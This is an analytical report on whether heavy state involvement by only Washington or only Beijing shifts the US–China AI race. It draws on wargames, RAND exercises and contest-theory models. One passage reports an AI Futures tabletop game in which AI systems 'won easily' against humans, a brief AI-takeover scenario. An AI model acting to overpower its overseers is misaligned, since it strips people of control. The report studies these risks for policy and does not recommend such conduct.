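# Whether state involvement on only one side tilts the U.S.–China AI race, and how much Western firms' talent advantage counts

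## What is a state role in an AI race, and how involved are Washington and Beijing today?

The AI race is the competition between American and Chinese developers, with or without government involvement, to build the most advanced artificial intelligence first. The American competitors are private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI). The Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. They compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Building one takes money, data, researchers and a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. A government can give its developers more of any of these or cut off a rival's supply.

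So far both governments have left firms to build frontier models. That could change on only one side. Many American discussions of the race credit U.S. and other Western firms with a talent advantage, meaning more, better or more productive researchers than the rival has. These measures can disagree. The usual headcount treats people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as the top AI researchers, and doesn't measure how much each of them gets done. If the advantage is real, a government on the other side might still outweigh it with money, chips or compulsion, and a government on the same side might add to it or weaken it.

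### What counts as winning

For many people in the American AI laboratories, winning means reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The argument that it matters who gets there first relies on a feedback loop. AI systems that can do AI research help to build systems that are even better at it, so a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. Some writers conclude that the first country to reach AGI could dominate all the others. Rendall and colleagues also report the objections that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything, and that espionage might make any lead short-lived.

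Soldiers and defence contractors tend to see the AI race as a contest to put the technology to military use. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that the country which fits new technology into war-fighting fastest wins, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The two governments have found a little common ground on military use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

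A country might also win by spreading AI through its economy or by selling its technology to other countries. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has described victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. Which country leads in this sense is hard to establish. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares three sets of figures, which are now old and did not measure quite the same thing. In a July 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. A McKinsey survey of March 2025 found nearly equal use, at 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese,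 though China still had far more users in total.

Below, "winning" mainly means reaching a capability first, the sense in which a few researchers or a sudden government project could decide the outcome. The other two senses still matter, because a government working hard at AI may be pursuing one of them instead.

### From standing back to ownership

A state role is whatever a government does to change the pace or direction of AI development. The lightest role is to stand back. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that Trump, on the first day of his second term, revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government.

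A government can try to slow a rival with export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A government can also subsidize its own firms, as China has done with electric vehicles. CSIS points out that Chinese subsidies often go to a whole sector rather than a chosen firm, which leads to fierce competition and thin margins. Total profits in electric vehicles, for example, fell by 33 percent between 2017 and 2024. Finally, a government can steer development by being a customer. The U.S. Defense Department gave Scale AI a $249 million deal in 2022, and the department's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

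In a public-private partnership, the state supplies money, protection or orders, and the firm keeps part of the control. A mild American example is the government's 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Nationalisation goes furthest, with the government taking ownership or full control of a developer. Neither country has done this to a leading AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders would go part of the way by giving the public half of firms such as OpenAI, but no legal mechanism exists for this, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. People usually cite the Manhattan Project, the U.S. Army's programme to build the atomic bomb, as the historical model. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended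 a similar programme to acquire AGI.

Governments combine these measures, which can conflict. A state may subsidise its laboratories while its visa policy turns away the people they want to hire. It may also keep researchers at home with exit controls, which require certain people to get state permission before leaving the country. The strength of a state's role is therefore a matter of judgement, and any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. Here, a government counts as heavily involved if it directs what the leading developers build, or if they depend on it for a large part of their money, compute or staff. This gives four cases: neither government is heavily involved, only Washington is, only Beijing is, or both are.

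| | Chinese government not heavily involved | Chinese government heavily involved |
|---|---|---|
| **U.S. government not heavily involved** | Neither | Only China |
| **U.S. government heavily involved** | Only the U.S. | Both |

"Only the U.S." and "only China" are the cases of a one-sided state role.

### The United States in late 2026

The most visible American measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also among the least binding. Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the pact is one page long. The pact calls for each company to put its models under four layers of checks, including evaluators from outside the firm and a board committee independent of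 management, and it refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and called it a start. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the same occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

Deadlines for the pledges came in December. By the 31st, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs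 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Companies that comply fully would still be free to choose what they build and how fast.

The administration's AI task force, which negotiated these dates, may matter more than the dates themselves. Chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, it adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. Having an intelligence chief lead the task force suggests that the White House sees frontier AI partly as a security matter, though the study does not commit anyone to act.

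An executive order of 2 June tied the state more closely to the laboratories. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry, again on a voluntary basis, to find and fix software vulnerabilities. It also led to a framework for government review of frontier systems, which the administration had not published by September. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. While the terms stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether early access will be only a safety check or will also become a way for officials to ask for particular capabilities.

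Trump told *TIME* in late September that he would not nationalise the leading laboratories but might take shares in them. Stan adds that OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake in July, and that both Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

Chip export controls are the one American measure with real force, and in 2026 the government both loosened and tightened them. The loosening came in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, changed how it reviews export licenses. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The change applies to Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States. The Information's *U.S. Commerce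 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say the official in charge of the controls pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The government also takes a cut of some of Nvidia's chip sales, which gives it a small financial interest in the trade it restricts.

Then, on 16 November, Washington tightened its controls with a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in someone else's data centre. The rule restricts sales to overseas data centres with owners or customers from countries under U.S. arms embargoes. It also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Department skipped the usual notice and comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI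 chips abroad* (2026). Nvidia, meanwhile, has stopped shipping the data-centre chips it is licensed to sell to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### China in late 2026

The Chinese government has published more plans for AI than the American government and directs its economy more closely. In 2017 it set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Its main current programme, the AI+ Initiative, promotes the use of AI across industries to address pressing concerns about growth and an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, adds that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state has also tried to increase the supply of compute and data for companies of all sizes, and it backs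 open-source models.

Around 80 percent of the competition for Chinese government support takes place at the local level, by CSIS's count, and the support is unpredictable: 34 percent of industries receive it for one year and 24.5 percent for more than a decade. CSIS argues that this uncertainty raises the cost of capital and leads investors to undervalue subsidised firms. The central government also has large investment funds. Chinese company registers list capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the third phase of the national semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, and about 60 billion yuan (some $8 billion) for a national AI fund set up in January 2025. The AI fund is meant for a whole industry but is smaller than the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI.

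Beijing's control over private AI firms is harder to measure than its spending. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services open to the public that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, Chinese models often censor politically sensitive subjects. But a law passed in April 2025 promised private businesses stronger protection of their rights. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, see this as a sign that state control is relaxing, though they acknowledge that the reforms are at an early stage. The ruling party could also withdraw the protection by rewriting the law. Still, there is much better evidence that the state has the power to command companies than that it has decided to set their research agendas.

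### Is China racing towards AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that it is not. They write that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is imminent and see present methods as a promising step that will probably fall short. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and nothing resembling a Manhattan Project has appeared. *Transformer* adds that the AI+ plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute. The lack of centralisation is the strongest evidence, because plans can be vague on purpose, but a national project to train the largest models would have to gather China's scarce chips in a few places. The *Transformer* article is not fully independent of the other, since it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

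The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, by contrast, have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and their models trail the American frontier by months, not years. Their spending looks small for that goal. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock-market listing, when Transformer compared its funding with Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. But low spending is weak evidence about intentions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. If so, they are holding back partly because they lack chips and capital, and could stop doing so once they have more of both.

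Some also worry that Beijing will join late. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, and Foreign Affairs' *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* likewise urges the United States to quickly form a strategy to stay ahead. Such predictions deserve some suspicion because people have made them for years, often with something to sell. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told U.S. intelligence officials that China had already launched an AGI Manhattan Project and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

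Much of the disagreement over whether China is racing goes away once we distinguish Chinese firms from the Chinese state. The firms are competing to build the most capable models they can, which is enough for an AI race in the sense used here. The evidence that the state is racing to AGI is thin. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China does "not yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

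### Which case is nearest

Today's situation is closest to the case where neither state is heavily involved. American labs are privately funded and have made promises to their government that it cannot enforce. Beijing has far more power over Chinese labs than Washington has over American ones, but so far it has focused on promoting the use of AI.

Someone could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. Chip controls have shaped the race more than any subsidy, and a person who counts them as heavy involvement would say the world is already in the "only the U.S." case. But the controls limit China's access to compute and leave American developers to run themselves. A person who considers Chinese industrial policy as a whole could equally answer "only China", but most of that policy is meant to promote adoption and cheap manufacturing.

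The Chinese half of this judgement is less certain. Reporters follow the American measures week by week, but assessments of China rely on published plans and outsiders' interpretations of them, and a secret programme would not appear in either until it grew large. The American position is also less settled than it was a year ago. A different case would describe the present if the US government took a shareholding that gave it a say over research, or if China pooled scarce chips for one or two chosen laboratories.

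## What did 43 wargames show about one-sided state involvement?

The claim that a one-sided state role could change the odds of the AI race comes largely from a game. In Intelligence Rising, small teams play governments and technology companies as AI grows more powerful, and a facilitator decides what their choices lead to. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, looked back on 43 games. They reported that U.S. and other Western firms tended to have better chances when both governments stood back, and that the race could be closer when only the Chinese state was heavily involved. They gave no result for cases where only the U.S. government was heavily involved. These findings rest on the impressions of three people who designed and ran the game, and its rules made some of the results likely from the start.

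### How a game works

The game began in July 2017 as a role-play with almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events with 3 to 70 players. In most of them, players took whatever actions they liked, and the outcome depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". In 2019, Avin and colleagues designed a more structured version for eight players, two each for the U.S. government, the Chinese government, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Each organisation had a limited amount of AI "talent" to divide among its research projects, and players rolled one die per unit of talent.

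The 43 later games kept the same four sides, though Microsoft sometimes replaced Alphabet and Baidu sometimes replaced Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, and then each team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind its players think of and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team may keep its own choices secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using dice and each team's scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget. Research advances through four levels. The highest is radically transformative AI, the designers' name for AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls again to find out whether it is safe.

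Moderators have a lot of discretion. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the U.S. team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. That is a reasonable guess, but a different moderator might have guessed differently, which would have changed the rest of the game.

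### Where the findings come from

The 43 games ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and took almost 200 hours in all. A typical game had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight online, and the rest in continental Europe and Singapore. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

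The paper mostly analyses what the facilitators remembered of the games. The designers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, including competition for research talent. Facilitators did so for only 17 of the 43 games. Later Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games to refresh their memories. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recur, and how running the game had changed the facilitator's own views. The three then sorted their answers into groups in a session that Saeri led.

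None of the three questions covered what happens when one government does more than the other. The remark about hands-off governments appears in a discussion of why cooperation is difficult, and the remark about China alone is a footnote to it. The facilitators agreed on five main insights for policymakers, none of which is about the effect of one-sided state involvement.

### What the facilitators reported for each case

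When both states were "minimally involved", U.S. and Western companies tended to have a better chance of developing radically transformative AI quickly and before Chinese companies. But the companies in these races often neglected safety, and the races sometimes provoked a violent response from China. Such attacks were more common when the race had narrowed to two American firms that were cutting corners on safety. In quite a few games, the runner-up, usually a government allied with its own country's firm, attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. So American firms' better chance of finishing first did not always make a good outcome for the United States more likely.

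When only the Chinese state was significantly involved, "the race can be more competitive", but the Chinese state and its company had to overcome the U.S. companies' "advantages in talent". This finding is in a footnote to the sentence about hands-off governments, so "more competitive" probably means compared with that case. If so, the claim is that Chinese state help narrows an American lead, which is much weaker than claiming that it puts China ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how often the Chinese side won in this case, or how it made up for the talent it lacked.

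Some moves they describe elsewhere suggest how it might have done so. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Late in a game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in cyber power, which allowed the bloc that was behind in research to steal the other's work. In one example, China nationalised Baidu and gained a decisive advantage in cyber power. In another, the Chinese government bribed Chinese nationals at Western AI firms to hand over secrets. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, mainly for compute, which set the Western companies back significantly. Tencent used slower methods, funding university scholarships and recruiting through its video games. If these examples are typical, the Chinese side mostly got round the American talent advantage and did little to remove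 it.

There is no result for the U.S. government acting alone, probably because that case hardly ever came up. The players for the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most of their turns at the same table, planning together, though nobody had told them to. For only Washington to be involved, they would have had to work separately. Games in which both governments were "minimally involved" throughout may also have been rare. In most games, the facilitators saw states race through their companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them, and in a large minority the states competed directly.

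The results are also too coarse to show a small lead. Each turn covers two years, and more than one team often reached radically transformative AI on the last turn. Some people in the American laboratories believe a lead of a few months would be decisive, but the game would usually record such a lead as a tie.

### Nationalisation and partnership in the two countries

The games provide more evidence about what each government did with its companies than about who won. In China, some degree of nationalisation was often implicit from the start, because the state and the firm coordinated their actions and research. Players also accepted complete nationalisation there, and it often worked to China's advantage.

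American governments usually waited until late in the game to act, and then tended to form a public-private partnership. In one example, the United States took a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division. The companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced system, while the state would defend them militarily if necessary. Governments very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a law that can let federal agencies take control of a firm's operations when national security depends on them. The facilitators thought the companies had by then become too rich and influential for such a drastic step. American firms also hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese firms did.

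These observations bear on the missing U.S.-only case but do not settle it. The U.S. government sometimes helped its firms in ways that could speed them up, such as by granting more visas to AI researchers. In quite a few games it also gave companies resources in return for work on autonomous weapons, which may have taken some of their researchers away from the race. Elections often distracted the government. They took place every second turn, and the facilitator decided them by a dice roll adjusted for circumstances. Government players sometimes used all their actions to improve their party's chances, and a new president from the other party often dropped the previous strategy.

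Gruetzemacher and colleagues nonetheless write that nationalisation was the most effective way to solve the coordination problem, especially together with international agreements, and that it offered the best chance of meeting the game's winning conditions. They advise governments to study it early and suggest that the United States prepare the legal means now, with ample safeguards. Their argument is mainly about safety, though. A state could also win by accumulating soft, hard or cyber power, so winning the game was not the same as building the most advanced AI first.

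### How much was built into the rules

When a U.S. team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator made it pass extra checks, including one that represented opposition in Congress and a soft-power contest that represented the company's lawyers. These checks are a sensible model of American politics, but the games cannot count as independent evidence that nationalisation is harder in the United States, because the designers built that belief into the rules. The three facilitators also handled nationalisations somewhat differently, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about the effect of a heavy state role.

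The talent advantage has a similar problem, because in this version of the game a single score for "AI talent" or "AI R&D" covers researchers, data and compute. A company with a high score might have the best scientists or just the most chips. The U.S. companies' "advantages in talent" mentioned in the footnote may therefore not come from their researchers. The designers added talent to the game around 2019, when they saw a critical mass of researchers at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, attracting others. They write that compute has since become a dominant factor, and they later added a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request.

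The published results of the 43 wargames do not include the teams' starting scores. If the American company started with a higher score than the Chinese one, its lead in games without state involvement came mostly from that difference. In the game's forerunner, teams rolled one die per unit of talent. If a project succeeds when any die shows a six, a team with three dice has a 42 percent chance of success and a team with six has a 67 percent chance. Such a game cannot show that talent helps, because its rules already assume so. A similar assumption is explicit in contest models. Whether American firms really have more or better researchers is a separate question, and recent headcounts put that advantage in doubt.

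The games are more credible on how people behave than on which country builds the technology first, which depends on the dice and the facilitator. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that experts and novices alike were bad at forecasting decisions in real conflicts when they imagined themselves in another person's position. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with one another were much more accurate. This is a reason to take seriously what the players chose to do, such as stealing research or forming partnerships late.

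Even the players' behaviour is less reliable on the Chinese side, because most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western roles. When they had the Chinese state and Tencent act as one, they may have been acting out a Western idea of China, whereas Beijing has so far left its firms to build frontier models. The choice of companies is also out of date. Start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, but the real competitors now include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

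The missing win rates might not have helped much. Suppose one of the four cases came up in ten games and the American side won seven of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 35 to 93 percent, even without allowing for facilitators who compared notes between games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses, including that the same people designed, ran and interpreted the game. The footnote is best read as an informed opinion about China, formed over several years of watching people play.

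### Other exercises

RAND, an American research institute, has run a larger series of exercises about AGI. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine crisis scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which only the Chinese state is involved at first. The participants advise the U.S. president. In the first turn, they learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading U.S. company announces that it has reached what it considers to be AGI and asks for direct government support.

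The exercise does not determine who wins, so it cannot confirm or refute the footnote, but it does show how a one-sided state role might not stay one-sided. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or counter China's. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. To help the U.S. laboratories, participants often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation, and also considered giving them access to sensitive or classified data, measures that address shortages of money, power or data rather than of researchers.

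The scenario depends on whether the reports are true, and participants spent time judging whether China's timetable was technically believable and whether the company really had what it claimed. Officials face this problem outside the games too, since Sam Altman told U.S. officials about a Chinese AGI project as early as 2017. A false report of a one-sided Chinese effort could bring in the U.S. government just as a true one could.

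Two of RAND's written scenarios suggest a different conclusion from Intelligence Rising. According to geopolitic.ro (2025), decentralised development of AGI strengthens America's rivals, especially China, in one scenario, while centralised development strengthens the United States in another. The scenarios are weak evidence about what Washington should do, because one dominant company could centralise development just as well as the government could.

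The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has come closer to varying which government takes the initiative. Its *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which decisive action by the U.S. and Chinese governments delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040. The group has run a tabletop game along similar lines. An American administration that was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expect led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In a second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one while the other human players acted as the organisers expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

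China lacked leverage in the second game. The United States had more compute and more influence abroad. In the first game, even economic partners such as Brazil had refused to support a Chinese counterproposal because they feared opposing the United States. In the second, China could lead on safety and put all its resources into closing the compute gap and still have nothing to offer an American government that did not want a deal. These were single games, known from one player's account, and the Chinese team was trying to stop the race rather than win it. The games also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left very little time to build chip factories or data centres. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese state has several turns of two years each, which may explain why its help could make the race closer there. This suggests that when a government steps in matters about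 as much as how heavily it intervenes.

None of these exercises changed only which government was heavily involved while keeping the players' starting positions and the rules the same. Even the narrower question of American intervention is open enough that CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended in August that policymakers run an exercise on when and how the United States might act to stop China from developing AGI. Testing the footnote would require playing all four cases many times, scoring researchers and compute separately, and recording who won.

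## Why would help from one government change the odds?

A mathematical model lets us change one government's role while holding everything else fixed, which the wargames did not do, but it leaves out most of the world. Economists have a standard model, called a contest, for rivals who put effort into winning a prize. Corchón's *The theory of contests* lists elections, lawsuits, lobbying and research awards among the model's uses. The simplest version treats each country as a single contestant. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured their equivalents for the United States and China.

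### The contest model

Let G₁ be the effective research effort of the American side and G₂ that of the Chinese side. "Effective" means that the model counts what the work achieves and not the hours or dollars that go into it. The American side's chance of winning, p, is its share of the total:

p = G₁ / (G₁ + G₂)

Winning is worth V to either side. A unit of effective effort costs the American side c₁ and the Chinese side c₂. The American side therefore expects to gain pV − c₁G₁, and it does best to add effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly what the unit costs. The Chinese side reasons in the same way, which gives two conditions:

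V × G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)² = c₁

V × G₁ / (G₁ + G₂)² = c₂

When both hold, neither side can gain by changing its own effort alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Adding the two conditions gives V / (G₁ + G₂) = c₁ + c₂, so

total effort = V / (c₁ + c₂)

Putting this total into the Chinese condition gives the American side's chance of winning:

p = c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

The odds depend only on relative costs. A more valuable prize makes both sides work harder but favours neither. The conditions imply that c₁G₁ = c₂G₂, so both sides spend the same amount, and the side with lower costs wins more often because it gets more for that money.

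The model represents talent as a lower cost of effort. Corchón shows that a contestant whose effort is more effective is mathematically the same as one whose effort is cheaper. If American researchers achieve twice as much with the same time and chips, each unit of effective effort costs them half as much. But this cost also depends on chips, electricity and salaries, so a high Chinese cost might reflect American export controls rather than less talented researchers. The wargame's single score for "AI talent" was ambiguous for the same reason.

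A government can change the odds by lowering its side's costs or by making its side value winning more. Only the ratio of cost to value matters, so doubling the value the Chinese side places on winning would have the same effect as halving its costs.

### A worked example

Suppose the prize is worth 100, a unit of effort costs the American side 1 and the Chinese side 3, and a government that gets heavily involved pays half of its side's costs.

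| Which government pays half the costs | U.S. side's cost | Chinese side's cost | U.S. effort | Chinese effort | Total effort | U.S. chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 3 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 25 | 75% |
| Only China | 1 | 1.5 | 24 | 16 | 40 | 60% |
| Only the U.S. | 0.5 | 3 | 24.5 | 4.1 | 28.6 | 86% |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 75% |

If only Beijing pays, the American side's chance of winning falls from 75 to 60 percent and total effort rises by 60 percent. Most of the extra effort is Chinese, but the American side also raises its effort by 28 percent. If it had kept its effort unchanged, its chance would have fallen to 53 percent. If only Washington pays, the American side's chance rises to 86 percent and Chinese effort falls by about a third. If both pay, the American side's chance returns to 75 percent and total effort doubles from its level when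 neither pays.

This agrees with the wargame designers' remark that Chinese state help made the race closer without removing the American advantage. The agreement is weak support, because the example starts with an American advantage, and the game may have too. To reach even odds in the example, Beijing would have to cut its side's costs by two-thirds, from 3 to 1.

State direction might also make research less productive, for instance if officials choose the wrong projects or good people leave. Suppose the Chinese side loses a quarter of its productivity when Beijing pays half the bill. Each unit of effective effort then costs it 1.5 divided by 0.75, or 2. The American side's chance of winning is 67 percent instead of 60, and Beijing would have to pay three-quarters of the costs to make the odds even. If the Chinese side lost half its productivity, paying half the bill would not improve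 its odds at all. If Washington subsidized the American side instead, a quarter off American productivity would leave that side with an 82 percent chance instead of 86.

The example can also separate talent from the other sources of cost. Suppose the Chinese side's threefold cost comes partly from chips and other inputs, which make its effort twice as expensive, and partly from researchers who get only two-thirds as much done with those inputs. If the researchers were equally good, the Chinese cost would be 2, and the American side would win 67 percent of the time without government help. A Chinese subsidy of one-half would then be enough for even odds. The talent gap therefore matters a good deal, because with it the same subsidy still leaves the American side clearly ahead.

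The model also assumes that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Corchón describes another version, introduced by Gordon Tullock, that raises each side's effort to a power before calculating the shares. With a power of one-half, luck matters more. The American side's chance starts at 63 percent, and a Chinese subsidy covering half the costs lowers it only to 55 percent. The odds are even only if both sides' costs are equal, whatever the power.

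### Why the trailing side gives up some of its effort

Help from the Chinese government made the American side work harder, while help from the American government made the Chinese side ease off. The return on one more unit of American effort is V × G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)², which rises with Chinese effort (G₂) while it is below American effort (G₁) and falls once it is above. A leader therefore has more reason to try when its rival gains, and a trailing side has less reason to try when the leader pulls away.

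Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, showed that if one side can commit in advance, a favourite commits to more effort than it would otherwise make and an underdog to less. A subsidy written into law is roughly this kind of commitment. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, tested the idea in a laboratory contest. Favourites who moved first put in more than the equilibrium amount, and underdogs often chose the best reply, though behaviour only partly matched the theory. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also cites several models of patent races in which firms watch one another's progress over time and those that fall behind may become discouraged.

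The argument is less reassuring for Washington than it seems, because a trailing state that does less research has not necessarily accepted defeat. In quite a few of the wargames, the runner-up attacked the leader instead.

### When a subsidy is worth its price

A government that pays half the costs must raise that money, so the calculation should include spending by both the firms and the state. With no subsidies, the Chinese side expects to win 25 (a quarter of 100) and spends 18.75, for a net gain of 6.25. With the Chinese subsidy, it expects to win 40, but firms and state together spend 48, for a net loss of 8. The American subsidy raises the American side's net gain from 56 to 61, even after counting the state's spending. If a Chinese government valued victory no more than its firms do, it would do best to tax its own laboratories, raising their cost from 3 to 5.

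No government is likely to do this, but in the model a subsidy could be a reasonable alternative. Beijing would gain from some subsidy if winning were worth more than 1.5 times as much to the state as to the firms. If the ratio were 2.4, its best policy would be to pay half the costs. Such ratios are plausible because a laboratory that builds the most advanced AI first would capture only part of its military and political value.

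James Brander and Barbara Spencer's 1983 model, in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, is more encouraging for a country that is behind. Two firms from different countries sell to a third country. Each government announces a research subsidy, then the firms choose how much research to do, and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's production costs, so a firm whose rival gets a subsidy expects that rival to produce more, and cuts back its own research and output. The subsidised firm takes part of the rival's profits, and its country gains more than the subsidy costs. Even the weaker country can gain this way, because the stronger country's firm also cuts back when its rival is subsidised. But if both governments subsidise, the two countries together end up worse off than if neither had. The same is true in the contest example, where subsidies on both sides reduce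 the American side's net gain from 56 to 37.5 and turn the Chinese side's gain into a loss of 12.5.

The two models differ in how a leader responds when a subsidised rival catches up. In Brander and Spencer's model, firms share a market, and a firm facing many cheaper competing goods loses little by cutting its own output. In the contest model, the firms are racing for one large prize, so a leader who retreats may lose everything. The AI race looks more like the contest in this respect, at least to people who think a short lead could become permanent. Some of RAND's participants also wanted to speed up American development in response to a Chinese project. If AI turns out to be an ordinary industry in which several firms share the customers, Brander and Spencer's model fits better, and a Chinese subsidy would be better value than the contest model suggests.

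### A closer race is usually less safe

In the contest model, the only bad outcome is losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects the safety of the winner's AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to a rival, where e measures the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

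Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the next team by an amount Δ. The trailing team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). Overtaking stops being attractive once s − Δ is no larger than s × (1 − e), which means that the leader can be as safe as s = Δ / e and no safer. (If the lead is larger than e, the leader can take every precaution.)

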